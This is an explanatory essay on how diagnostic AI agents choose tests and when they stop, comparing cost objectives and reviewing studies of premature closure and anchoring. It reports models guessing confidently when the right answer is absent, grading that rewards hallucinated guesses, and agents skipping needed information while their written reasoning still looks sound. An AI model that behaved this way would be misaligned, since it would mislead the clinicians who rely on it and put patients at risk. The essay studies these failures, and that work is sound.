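Cooper and colleagues tested CuriosiTree in a simulated clinic, with the model Llama-3.1-70B as the doctor and other prompted models as the patient and the laboratory. On each turn the agent compared 20 candidate actions of four kinds: reasoning further (cost 1), searching Wikipedia (1), asking the patient a question (2) and ordering a laboratory test (3). The researchers call these costs largely arbitrary. They ran 50 trials for each of ten diseases. In the main text they report the results for lupus, where CuriosiTree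 reached the right diagnosis more often and at lower cost than choosing at random or asking the model to rate its own options.

To estimate information gain, the program has the model simulate the result of each action. Without further instruction, the model's simulated results varied too little, so the researchers had it simulate results as if each of its leading diagnoses in turn were correct. The program scores each simulated result by the share of current candidates it eliminates. Each decision takes many extra model calls, which do not count against the budget.

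If an imagined result contradicts every candidate diagnosis on the list, the program gives it a score of zero, the same as a result that reveals nothing. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the method implicitly assumes the true diagnosis is among the candidates. This flaw matters for safety because the agent has no incentive to order a test that could show the whole list to be wrong, even though such a test is often the most valuable one a doctor can order.

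The reasoning steps also fit the theory badly. In sequential design theory, each test produces a new observation, which rethinking old results does not. The researchers examined 95 reasoning steps that did not immediately lead to a diagnosis. The leading diagnosis stayed the same in 84% of them, and the probabilities became more concentrated in 62%. Some of that concentration may be justified, because a model that thinks longer can combine its evidence more accurately. But an agent that stops at a confidence threshold can reach it partly by reasoning without new evidence, and in this clinic a reasoning step costs a third as much as a laboratory test.

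## What accuracy per dollar rewards, and how other objectives differ

Sequential design theory supplies rules for choosing tests and stopping, but somebody first has to decide how accuracy counts against cost. Let A be the share of cases an agent gets right and C its average cost per case. Developers can choose among four main objectives:

- Accuracy per dollar: make A / C as large as possible.
- Cost penalty: make A − λC as large as possible, where λ is the penalty per dollar.
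- Budget cap: make A as large as possible while spending stays under a maximum.
- Error constraints: make C as small as possible while the probability of each named kind of mistake stays under its limit.

Accuracy per dollar is attractive because the developer doesn't have to choose a number. A penalty requires choosing λ, a cap requires a maximum, and error constraints require limits, and reasonable people will disagree about all of them. But using the ratio still puts a value on correct answers, even though nobody chose that value.

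### The stopping condition of a ratio

Suppose an agent's present policy has accuracy A at average cost C, and one more test would add *a* to the accuracy and *c* to the cost. The ratio improves if

(A + a) / (C + c) > A / C.

Multiplying out and cancelling the common term leaves

a / c > A / C.

An agent that maximizes accuracy per dollar should buy a test only if the test's added accuracy per dollar exceeds the average so far. A cheap, reliable test can still fail this condition, because the first dollars spent on a case usually add the most accuracy, which makes the average too high for later tests to exceed.

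If answering costs nothing, the agent should never test at all. A free guess that is sometimes right has an unbounded ratio. In practice each case has some fixed cost, F, such as the fee for a visit, and the agent's behaviour then depends on how large F is. For the test that is right 80% of the time, with all costs measured in tests, the best policies are:

| Policy | Accuracy | Average cost | Has the highest ratio when F is |
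|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50% | F | below 1.67 |
| Run one test | 80% | F + 1 | 1.67 to 10 |
| Stop at a lead of two | 94.1% | F + 2.94 | 10 to 38.3 |
| Stop at a lead of three | 98.5% | F + 4.85 | 38.3 to 147 |

The first boundary, for example, is the value of F at which 0.5/F equals 0.8/(F + 1).

These decisions should not depend on F, since the agent incurs it whatever it does. Under a cost penalty, F lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so it does not affect which policy scores best. Under a ratio, including the clinic's rent in the cost per case makes the agent examine patients more thoroughly. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), which recommends plotting agents' cost against their accuracy, separates the one-time cost of designing an agent from the cost of each run. If a developer spread the design cost over all cases and trained on the ratio, the agent would test less as the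 number of cases grew, even though the cases themselves were no different.

Some researchers already score agents this way. *OTC* (2025) presents a training method meant to raise "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) reports how a small language model trained with this method performed on a 2025 mathematics competition. The model answered 20.0% of problems correctly, compared with 23.3% under an earlier training method, but it made 1.1 calls per problem instead of 2.3. Its productivity was therefore 80% higher, at 18.2 instead of 10.1.

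Fang and Sun's method did better on easy school problems, where a larger model improved from 91.0% to 92.8% while its calls fell from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem. Both changes are real gains, but tool productivity would rise from about 110 to 4,640, which is hardly a sensible measure of the improvement. The untrained model, which solved 61.9% with no tools, would have infinite productivity.

### The value hidden in the ratio

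An agent that maximises A / C behaves as though a correct answer were worth C / A, its own average cost per correct answer. In the 80% example with a fixed cost of ten tests, running one test gives 80% accuracy for a total cost of 11 tests, or 13.75 tests per correct answer. An agent with a cost penalty switches between a lead of one and a lead of two when a correct answer is worth exactly 13.75 tests. At that value the two agents are solving the same problem, but the developer chose the value only for the agent with the cost penalty.

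The ratio also implies a lower dollar value for accuracy as the agent improves. If an agent learns to reach the same accuracy at half the cost, the next test must add twice as much accuracy per dollar as before to be worth buying.

Dividing a test's value by its cost does no harm when the threshold is fixed. *T2I-SEH* (2026) describes a system that corrects the output of an image generator and treats each trial image as a test. It ranks possible trials by value of information per unit of cost (VOI / c) and runs another only if the highest ratio exceeds a fixed threshold η. This is the same as requiring VOI > ηc, which is a cost penalty. Accuracy per dollar causes trouble because it compares each test with a running average of everything the agent has done.

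### The ratio applied to SDBench

Dividing each SDBench system's accuracy by its cost, with the 2025 figures of Nori and colleagues, gives this ranking:

| System | Accuracy | Correct diagnoses per $100,000 | Wrong diagnoses per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, budgeted ($2,396 a case) | 79.9% | 33.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt ($2,745) | 49.3% | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| MAI-DxO, unconstrained ($4,735) | 81.9% | 17.3 | 3.8 |
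| MAI-DxO, ensemble ($7,184) | 85.5% | 11.9 | 2.0 |

GPT-4o is wrong in half of its cases, but on accuracy per dollar it ranks above two settings that are right more than 80% of the time. For the same money, it misdiagnoses nine times as many patients as the ensemble. The ratio ignores the wrong diagnoses in the last column because they don't change its numerator.

An even less accurate system could rank first on accuracy per dollar. At $300 a case, the question-only setting would need an accuracy of just over 10% to beat every system in the table.

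The budgeted setting deserves to rank above GPT-4o, which costs more and is less accurate. Choosing between the budgeted setting and the ensemble is harder. The ensemble costs another $4,788 a case and adds 5.6 percentage points of accuracy, or about $85,500 for each extra correct diagnosis. That could be worth paying for a treatable cancer but absurd for a rash that will clear up by itself. Accuracy per dollar favors the budgeted setting in both cases, because that setting costs only about $3,000 per correct diagnosis, and an upgrade raises the ratio only if each extra correct diagnosis costs less than that. The ensemble would have the better ratio only if the hospital added about $66,000 of overhead to the cost of every case.

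Researchers make the same kind of judgement in prose. In *CDPR* (2026), a diagnostic agent correctly diagnosed 30.06% of a difficult private set of cases and spent $16.58 per case on examinations. A competing agent correctly diagnosed 34.24% and spent $263.17 per case. *CDPR* calls giving up about four percentage points for a sixteenth of the cost "the more relevant trade-off in real clinical deployment". The competitor's additional correct diagnoses cost about $5,900 each. Whether that is too much depends on what illnesses those patients had. *CDPR* attributes the competitor's advantage to complex cases that need several kinds of examination.

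### Stating what a correct answer is worth

With a cost penalty, the developer has to state how much a correct answer is worth. If a correct diagnosis is worth W dollars, λ is 1/W. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains a model to use image tools, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.05 for each tool call beyond the sixth. Leaving aside the other terms in that reward, a seventh call must raise accuracy by more than five percentage points to increase the expected reward.

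Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose setting such numbers from the economics of each use. Their score for an answer is

−(cost + price of latency × delay + price of error if the answer is wrong),

with a further price when the system declines to answer. The price of error is what the user would pay to avoid one mistake. For medical diagnosis they estimate it from malpractice suits. They take an average payout of $500,000, assume that two-thirds of suits follow a genuine error, and put suits at one per 100,000 diagnoses and errors at one per 100. The result is

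$500,000 × (2/3) × (1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333.

Elsewhere in the paper they give about $1,000, or a range from $100 to $1,000.

On SDBench, an agent that priced an error at even $1,000 should ask its questions and guess, without ordering any tests. The budgeted setting costs $2,096 more than a single visit, so even if questions alone never led to a correct diagnosis, the tests would cost about $2,600 per correct diagnosis. The estimate is far too low for these patients because it measures what an error costs the doctor in court. By Zellinger and Thomson's figures, only about one error in 1,500 leads to a suit, and the estimate leaves out the harm to the other 1,499 patients.

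Their main recommendation, that developers should usually pay for the most capable model, holds up better. It concerns the cost of computation, which Nori and colleagues put at about $0.15 a case on SDBench, less than almost any plausible price of error. It doesn't extend to agents that spend thousands of dollars on scans.

If λ is wrong, someone can at least see its value, object that avoiding a missed diagnosis is worth more than $1,000, and change it. The $3,000 implied by the ratio appears nowhere in the objective, and it would change with the next version of the agent.

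### The setting that no penalty selects

Under a linear penalty, some settings never score highest, whatever value W is placed on a correct diagnosis. In the SDBench figures, this is true of the unconstrained setting, which has 81.9% accuracy. The budgeted setting scores highest when W is below $85,500, and the ensemble does when W is higher. At exactly $85,500 those two tie, and the unconstrained setting scores $629 a case lower.

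On a graph of accuracy against cost, a straight line from the budgeted setting to the ensemble passes through 82.6% accuracy at $4,735. The unconstrained setting is below that line, so a linear penalty on cost can't select it, because such a penalty can only select points on the outer edge of the graph. A $5,000 cap on average spending, or a requirement of at least 81% accuracy, could select it.

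Losing this option matters less than it seems. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof that choosing at random between two policies can achieve any combination of average error and average cost on the line joining them, because both averages are linear in the probability of each choice. A hospital that sent a random 49% of patients to the ensemble and the rest to the budgeted panel would spend the same $4,735 a case and get 82.6% right. If it wanted only 81.9%, it could send 36% to the ensemble and spend about $4,100 a case. Doctors may well object to deciding by lottery who gets the more thorough investigation, which would be a reason to use an objective that can select one policy for every patient.

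The accuracy gap between 81.9% and the line is also only about two of the 304 cases, so another run of the benchmark could easily put the unconstrained setting on the other side.

### Caps and error constraints

Under a budget cap, an agent gains nothing by leaving money unspent, so it should buy whatever raises accuracy most within the cap. MAI-DxO's budgeted setting works roughly like this, although Dr. Stewardship's instructions also discourage waste when spending is below the cap.

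Applying the cap to each case rather than to the average makes a large difference. In the 80% example, a limit of three tests per patient allows at most 89.6% accuracy, because the agent must answer even when the results split two to one. If the limit is an average of three, the agent can keep testing each patient until one answer leads by two results, which gives 94.1% accuracy with 2.94 tests on average. It uses fewer tests on patients whose results agree, which leaves more for the others. A cap on each case prevents this, and it cuts off testing for the most puzzling patients first.

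Error constraints fix the required accuracy and leave cost to be minimised. The agent keeps testing until it meets the limits, as in Wald's test, and price affects only how it gets there. Once it has met them, further accuracy has no value. *ParetoSaddler* (2026), a method for tuning the prompts and code around a model, illustrates this last point. Set to minimise cost while keeping to a required quality level, it brought the cost down to $0.82 a task on one agent benchmark and $0.44 on another. Both were below the cost of the cheapest settings it chose when exploring the whole trade-off between quality and cost. A quality floor like this applies to the average, so an agent can meet it and still do badly on one dangerous kind of case unless a constraint covers that kind of error specifically.

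Zellinger and Thomson prove that, under certain regularity conditions, prices and constraints lead to the same set of policies. For each price of error there is a limit on the error rate that produces the same agent, and the reverse also holds. An economist would call the price the shadow price of the constraint. The two still behave differently when conditions change after the developer has written the objective. Suppose that in the 80% example a test costs $500 and its price then doubles:

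| Objective | Accuracy at $500 a test | Accuracy at $1,000 a test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per dollar, with a $300 visit fee | 50% | 50% |
| Cost penalty, with a correct answer worth $10,000 | 94.1% | 80% |
| Cap of $1,500 on each patient's tests | 89.6% | 80% |
| Least cost, with errors limited to 6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

The agent with the error limit keeps its accuracy and lets the average bill for tests rise from $1,471 to $2,941. The penalised and capped agents both become less accurate, the penalised one because the last few percentage points of accuracy are no longer worth their price. At either price, the ratio agent guesses, because the visit fee is less than the price of 1.67 tests. When a developer can't predict the price of tests but knows which mistakes would be unacceptable, the error limit is the only one of these objectives that protects patients from a change in prices.

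### When a ratio is the right objective

Accuracy per dollar does fit some work, and psychologists have studied the clearest case. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, analyse tasks in which a person watches a field of moving dots and reports which way they are drifting. Each answer brings on the next trial after a delay. Someone who wants as many rewards as possible in a fixed session should maximise the reward rate,

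(1 − error rate) / (decision time + all other time per trial).

Time spent on one trial is taken from the next, so the comparison with an average is correct here. The delay between trials corresponds to F. As the delay shrinks towards zero, the best strategy approaches guessing instantly, which is right only half the time but allows very many trials. The best evidence threshold rises without limit as the delay grows. Under a weighted sum of decision time and errors, which is the same as the cost penalty, the best threshold doesn't depend on the delay.

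For a clinic with a fixed budget and a long queue, each $100,000 buys 33.3 correct diagnoses from the budgeted panel and 11.9 from the ensemble. If patients who are turned away get no diagnosis, the budgeted panel helps far more people. This conclusion depends on money saved on one patient paying for another, and on wrong diagnoses doing no harm. For the same money, GPT-4o gives 6.1 more correct diagnoses than the ensemble but also 16.5 more wrong ones, so it is better only if the harm from a wrong diagnosis is less than about 37% of the benefit from a correct one.

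Bogacz and colleagues also consider a reward rate that includes a penalty for each error. If the penalty equals the reward for a right answer, a guess in the 80% example is worth nothing on average. Running one test is then better than guessing at any fixed cost, and the agent should wait for a lead of two once F exceeds the cost of 3.1 tests, rather than ten. The penalty removes much of the incentive to answer too early, but the developer has to choose its size. People seem to apply such a penalty without being asked, since in experiments that Bogacz and colleagues review, participants favoured accuracy over reward even when told to maximise reward.

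The other good case for a ratio is work in which somebody can recognise a wrong answer and try again. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's cost-of-pass on a problem as its cost per attempt divided by its probability of success. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds with probability R needs 1/R attempts on average, so this is the expected cost of getting one correct answer. A coding agent that fixes a particular bug 25% of the time at $2 an attempt has a cost-of-pass of $8, while one that fixes it 80% of the time at $10 an attempt has a cost-of-pass of $12.50. If an automatic test suite reliably detects bad fixes, it makes sense to run the cheaper agent until it succeeds.

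The check has to be cheap as well as reliable. If reviewing each attempt takes $5 of a programmer's time, the costs become $28 and $18.75, and the order reverses. Erol and colleagues' formula can include such costs, but their main results leave them out.

Zellinger and Thomson object that repeated attempts at the same question do not reliably produce a correct answer. An agent with 50% accuracy may solve the same half of its problems every time and never solve the rest. Erol and colleagues partly avoid this by estimating success separately for each problem and assigning an infinite cost where the model never succeeds. To keep averages finite, they let a human expert take over whenever that is cheaper than using the model, so the expert's estimated fee acts as the price of failure. When they recalculated the fee at Indian wages, the results shifted slightly towards cheap, less accurate models,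 because handing failed problems to an expert cost less.

They also show how badly the measure fails without a way to recognise success. They had a small model pick multiple-choice answers at random on a set of graduate-level science questions, and its cost-of-pass was $0.00021, compared with $8.07 for the best real model. A random guesser eventually hits the right option, but nobody without the answer key would know which attempt it was. A doctor has no answer key either, and often learns that a diagnosis was wrong only when the treatment fails. The remedies they suggest include adding a charge for failed attempts and requiring several successes in a row.

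### How to average a ratio

Where a ratio is appropriate, the developer must still choose between dividing the totals and averaging the ratios of individual cases. Suppose an agent has two patients and can diagnose one correctly for $400. For the other, it can spend $8,000 on a correct diagnosis or $400 on a guess that is certain to be wrong.

| Measure | Diagnose both | Guess on the second patient |
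|---|---|---|
| Total correct per $1,000 of total spending | 0.24 | 1.25 |
| Average of each patient's correct answers per $1,000 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Average cost-of-pass | $4,200 | infinite |

Dividing the totals, as tool productivity does, gives the agent a strong reason to abandon the expensive patient, whose bill lowers the ratio for the whole caseload. The more routine cases there are, the higher the average that a difficult patient's tests have to match. Averaging the patients' own ratios removes that link but gives the expensive patient very little weight, and averaging cost-of-pass lets a single hopeless case dominate the average. The per-patient measures also offer little protection, since the $400 guess would win on all three measures if it were right just over 5% of the time.

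## Why agents stop before the evidence is in

Sometimes an agent stops early because stopping is the best policy under its objective. In the 80% example, an agent that maximises accuracy per dollar with a $300 visit fee guesses without running a single test. In other cases, another test would serve the agent's objective better, but the agent misjudges what it knows. For example, an agent that earns $10,000 for a correct answer and pays $500 a test should keep testing until one disease leads by two results. If it answers after the first result, it nets $441 less per case on average than if it had waited.

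These agents need different repairs. The first one's fault is in what its developer asked for, so better probabilities will not make it test more. The second needs better probabilities or better planning. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes a further possibility, in which a model gives a diagnosis despite having low confidence in it, because its decision policy favours responding. Training with a cost penalty can produce such a policy too. To find out which fault a model has, the paper suggests pairing cases that contain enough information with cases that don't, and recording the model's confidence and whether it answers, asks or abstains. On the incomplete cases, high confidence points to bad probabilities, and low confidence followed by an answer points to the decision policy.

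### Premature closure in doctors

The term premature closure comes from research on human error. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon collected 100 diagnostic errors by internists from hospital quality reviews, voluntary reports and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety of the errors involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers reviewed the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed everything that contributed to each error.

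Seven of the 100 diagnostic errors were nobody's fault. The other 93 had 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the errors, and system faults, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, contributed to 65%. The most common single cause was premature closure, defined as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause.

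The study shows what errors have in common, but not how often stopping early leads to one, because it includes no cases in which a doctor stopped just as soon and was right. There may be a great many of those. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, and AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, warns of hindsight and outcome bias in such judgements. An alternative diagnosis that looks reasonable after the autopsy may not have seemed worth testing for beforehand. With six factors per case, preventing premature closure would also not necessarily have prevented the error.

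### Overconfident probabilities

Suppose an agent repeats a test until it is 90% sure which of two answers is right. If it knows the test is right 80% of the time, it waits until one answer leads by two results, and it gets 94% of cases right. If it believes the test is right 95% of the time, a single result makes it 95% sure, so it stops there and gets only 80% right. An agent that underrates the test runs more tests than it needs. If it believes the test is right 60% of the time, it waits for a lead of six, which takes ten tests on average instead of three.

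According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), language models systematically overestimate the probability that they are right, partly because they are trained on human ratings and raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. An agent can also move towards its confidence threshold by reasoning, without any new result, as in the simulated clinic of Cooper and colleagues.

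### All-or-nothing grading

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under such grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

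Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way. One is SWE-bench, which credits a coding agent only if its patch passes the tests. Their later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), makes the same case against accuracy as the headline measure. SDBench also grades this way, so a panel that concluded "unclear, refer to a specialist" would get no credit.

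Under all-or-nothing grading, an agent with free tests has no reason to stop gathering evidence, because another test can only improve its chance of earning the point. But a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer, so an agent that runs out of budget, or finds the next test too expensive, loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that access to a search engine doesn't remove this incentive, because the grading still rewards guessing whenever a search turns up nothing conclusive.

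Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine points.

The deduction also makes testing more worthwhile. Suppose each point is worth $10,000 in the 80% example and a test still costs $500. The agent should stop at a lead of two if there is no deduction or a deduction of one point. With a three-point deduction (a target of 75%) it should wait for a lead of three, and with a nine-point deduction it should wait for a lead of four, which gives 99.6% accuracy. A small deduction may therefore get an agent to abstain when it is ignorant without getting it to gather more evidence.

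### When the right answer is not on the list

An agent with well-calibrated beliefs about its tests can still reach a wrong conclusion if its hypotheses don't include the true answer. Suppose the agent with the 80% accurate test is choosing between diseases A and B, but the patient has C, for which the test points to A or B at random. By chance, one disease eventually leads by two results, after four tests on average, and the agent stops and reports 94% confidence in a disease the patient does not have. If the developer requires a lead of three, the agent runs nine tests on average and reports 98.5% confidence in a wrong diagnosis.

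Something like this happened in SDBench's hand-sanitiser case, where plain o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning and spent $3,431 to reach a wrong diagnosis. It did not stop early, but neither the brain scan nor the EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) that it ordered could detect alcohol in the blood. The MAI-DxO panel reached the correct diagnosis for $795 because it considered poisons available inside a hospital from the first round.

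An agent can thus stop considering alternatives, an error known as premature closure, long before it stops paying for tests. Raising its budget then buys more evidence about the wrong question. The developers chose this single case to illustrate the system's strengths, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) measured a simpler version of the problem in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. They took multiple-choice questions from the medical collections MedQA and AfriMed-QA and removed the correct option from half of them. They told five models to pick the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate. When the correct option was missing, the models still picked an answer about 70% of the time. Rates ranged from 55% to 81% on MedQA and from 53% to 82% on AfriMed-QA, with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest and Claude Opus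 4.7 highest on both.

A prompt encouraging the models to abstain when uncertain lowered the average to 48%. Four of the models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions. The fifth, Grok 3, improved most, from 75% to 29% on MedQA, but lost substantially more accuracy on the intact questions.

These rates may exaggerate how models behave when they write their own list of options, because an exam question implies that one of its options is right. But Handler and colleagues found a related pattern in 861 open-ended questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. When a question lacked necessary context, the models held back much more often if they saw a sign of danger. They answered inappropriately in 73% to 96% of cases with no obvious sign of danger, compared with 5% to 36% of cases that sounded urgent.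 None of these tasks let a model order a test, so they measure how willing it is to answer on little evidence, not how it chooses what to investigate.

### Tests that can only agree

Even when an agent is already considering the right answer, it can choose tests that are unlikely to contradict the answer it favours. In Peter Wason's classic 1960 experiment, participants learned that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and proposed further triples to find out what it was. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" may try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, and be told that both fit, because the actual rule was any three increasing numbers. Only a triple that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1-2-3, can show that the real one is broader.

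*Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that six of Wason's 29 participants announced the correct rule on their first attempt and 21 eventually found it. Those who tried more triples that contradicted their own hypothesis tended to find the rule sooner and more often. The paper measures the same tendency in language models by the ratio of contradicting to confirming triples. The best language model solved 26% of an earlier set of 50 such puzzles, but a low success rate alone doesn't show that confirming tests were the cause.

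Testing a case that fits one's hypothesis can still be useful. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), which turns Wason's task into a game about the meanings of words, describes a distinction made by Klayman and Ha. If the hypothesis is broader than the truth, a case that fits the hypothesis may not fit the truth, and so may refute it. If the hypothesis is too narrow, as in Wason's task, every case that fits it also fits the truth, so only a case outside it can expose the error. MAI-DxO's blood test for IgG4-related disease was useful because it could count against the panel's leading diagnosis, and it did.

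How strongly a result supports one hypothesis depends partly on how probable that result would be if a rival hypothesis were true. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a patient has disease A rather than B, and a test comes back positive in 95% of patients with A and 90% of patients with B. A positive result raises the probability of A only to 80.9%, and five independent positives of this strength would raise it to 84%. An agent that considers only how well each result fits A will count these as five strong confirmations and stop testing. Bayes' rule prevents this error, provided the agent also works out how probable each result would be under B. A language model that reasons through the evidence in words may skip that step.

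### Looking only one test ahead

An agent can also have perfect probabilities and a complete list, and stop too soon because of the way it plans. In the 80% example, suppose it runs a fixed number of tests, takes the majority answer, and guesses if there is a tie:

| Tests | Accuracy | Added by the last test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 80% | 30 points |
| 2 | 80% | 0 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 9.6 points |
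| 4 | 89.6% | 0 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 4.6 points |

The second test adds nothing by itself, because a contrary result only restores the tie. A one-step planner values each test as if it had to answer right after it, so it stops at 80% accuracy even if another test costs only a cent.

Evaluating the next two tests as a package also undervalues them. At $500 each, the pair costs $1,000 and adds 9.6 percentage points, worth $960. But the agent needs the third test only if the second disagrees with the first, which happens 32% of the time. If it buys the third test only in that case, the same 9.6 points cost $660 on average, and the agent comes out $300 ahead. Its gain rises to the full $441 if it is willing to keep testing after further ties.

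The designers of early diagnostic programs knew about this weakness. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991) explain that developers used one-step planning because the number of possible test sequences grows exponentially. They also note that this approach is inconsistent, because the program assumes it will act after one test but then repeats the calculation and may run another. Their alternative first checks whether any single test is worth its cost. If none is, it ranks the tests and calculates whether running the first two, the first three or some larger group would be worth the cost. If any group would be, the program runs the first test in that group and starts again.

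This partly fixes the problem. In the 80% example, at a lead of one, the one-step planner never continues, their method continues when a test costs less than $480, and full planning continues up to $727. Between $480 and $727, their method still stops too soon because it counts the cost of a whole group of tests, as though the agent had to buy all of them.

The practical harm of one-step planning is uncertain. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 experiment by Gorry in which it did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. One likely reason is that doctors have many tests to choose from. At 80% confidence, a test that is right 90% of the time can change the answer by itself, so a one-step planner assigns it value. The planner stops too soon only when no single available test could change the answer, which becomes more likely as confidence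 rises.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The zeros in the table are an instance of a general result. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no value at the margin. Chade and Schlee (2001) set out the conditions in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. There are finitely many possible truths and possible results, the results become informative gradually as the amount of information rises from zero, and the best decision doesn't jump as soon as any evidence arrives.

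Free information never has a negative value, so if a small amount is worth nothing and a larger amount is worth something, the value must rise at an increasing rate over some range. Economists call this a non-concavity, since a concave curve would flatten from the start. According to Chade and Schlee, buyers will therefore not purchase small quantities of information, and their demand will jump as the price falls. The 80% agent behaves this way at a lead of one. It buys no more tests above $727 each, but just below that price it buys 1.9 more on average.

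In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) explains that each decision is the best one over a whole region of beliefs, so evidence that cannot move an agent's belief out of its current region is worthless. For example, an agent that is 80% confident in A will answer A unless new evidence lowers its confidence below 50%.

But Whitmeyer also proves that the result depends on how information is measured and who chooses it. If the agent can choose the most useful evidence of a given amount, measured for instance by the expected fall in entropy, even a tiny amount has positive value. For example, an agent that is 80% confident in a diagnosis might choose between two weak tests. The first is right 60% of the time, carries 0.019 bits, and can never change the agent's answer. The second reveals the disease in 1% of patients and otherwise shows nothing. It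 carries only 0.007 bits but raises accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. An agent with a small budget can therefore gain more from a slim chance of a decisive result than from a weak hint.

A small amount of information also becomes valuable to someone who knows that more will follow, which is the starting point of *Free Information Acquisition* (2023), an economic model with a laboratory experiment. If the 80% agent is certain to receive a third result free, the second becomes worth 9.6 percentage points, or $960. A coding agent that knows a reviewer will run the full test suite may therefore have more reason to do a quick check of its own.

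Some narrowing of attention is rational for the same reason. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* studies how to divide a limited number of measurements among several alternatives when the goal is to pick the best one. With many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some completely than to measure all of them a little, although the value of measuring an alternative repeatedly does become concave after enough measurements. An agent on a small budget may therefore be right to drop half its list, but an observer who sees only that it dropped them cannot distinguish this from premature closure.

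### Anchoring over several rounds of tests

A benchmark needs several stages to test for premature closure in an agent that gathers its own evidence. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Doctors wrote new cases for it so that no model could have seen them in training. Each case has three rounds: a first appointment, a week in hospital and the planning of long-term treatment. In every round the model requests one item of information at a time, then commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

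The 32 models tested scored 56% on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%. The models obtained 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but 26% in the last, when they often asked for only one or two items. They did not read the genetic results that the choice of treatment depends on. Models that gathered more information scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69, although stronger models may simply be better at both.

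The scores don't penalise requests for information, so the models had no scoring incentive to limit them. This suggests that stopping early was an error or a habit from earlier training, not a rational choice. Braitsch and colleagues offer several explanations. By the last round, the history of a case can exceed 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and models use long conversations poorly. Their training also consists mostly of complete cases, in which someone else has already chosen the tests.

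Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right in the last round. This figure overstates anchoring because the standard gets stricter each round and "partly right" counts as a failure. A model that correctly moved to acute myeloid leukaemia but left out the genetic subtype would count as never having recovered. For the same reason, half of the 307 diagnoses that were right at first "deteriorated". The models mostly had the right broad disease but didn't refine it when the genetic data became available. Recovery also varied widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.5 correcting all six of its early errors and Qwen3 Next 80B correcting one of 14.

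The models' written reasoning gave little sign that they had stopped too early. When Claude Opus 4.6 graded 1,008 reasoning traces from 17 of the models, 91% met a published threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning, and only 8.8% contained an identifiable error such as anchoring or premature closure. The grader judged each step against what the model knew at the time, and the error categories excluded incomplete investigation, which the benchmark measured separately. Because a model can reason well from too little evidence, anyone monitoring an agent for premature closure would need to check what information it didn't request.

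In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 222 cases in which MedGemma, a Google medical model, ordered its own tests, and analysed the 155 that contained errors. One of the three recurring faults was unreliable updating, in which the model either kept its first diagnosis despite contrary evidence (anchoring) or switched between unrelated diagnoses. They count the two together, so the study gives no separate rate for anchoring.

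Their training experiment supports the explanation about complete cases. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 32,681 examples drawn from step-by-step diagnoses. On an existing benchmark, the share of reference tests it ordered rose from 36% to 58%, and its diagnostic accuracy rose from 51% to 74%. The examples also taught it to interpret results, so the extra tests may not account for the whole gain.

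*CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark of patients with several diseases at once, cautions that terms such as anchoring describe what researchers have seen in doctors and don't identify the mechanism behind similar output from a model. A model that stops asking questions in round three may be overconfident, may have lost track of a long conversation, or may never have learned to ask.

### A role that looks for contrary evidence

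One popular remedy is to give one role the job of arguing against the leading answer, as MAI-DxO does with Dr. Challenger. Nori and colleagues read cases in which the unconstrained panel and plain o3 disagreed on the diagnosis. The panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course, while o3 seemed to anchor on its first impression and ordered tests that were reasonable for its current list of diagnoses but not especially informative. They credit the panel's behavior to Dr. Challenger and to Dr. Hypothesis, who keeps the ranked list.

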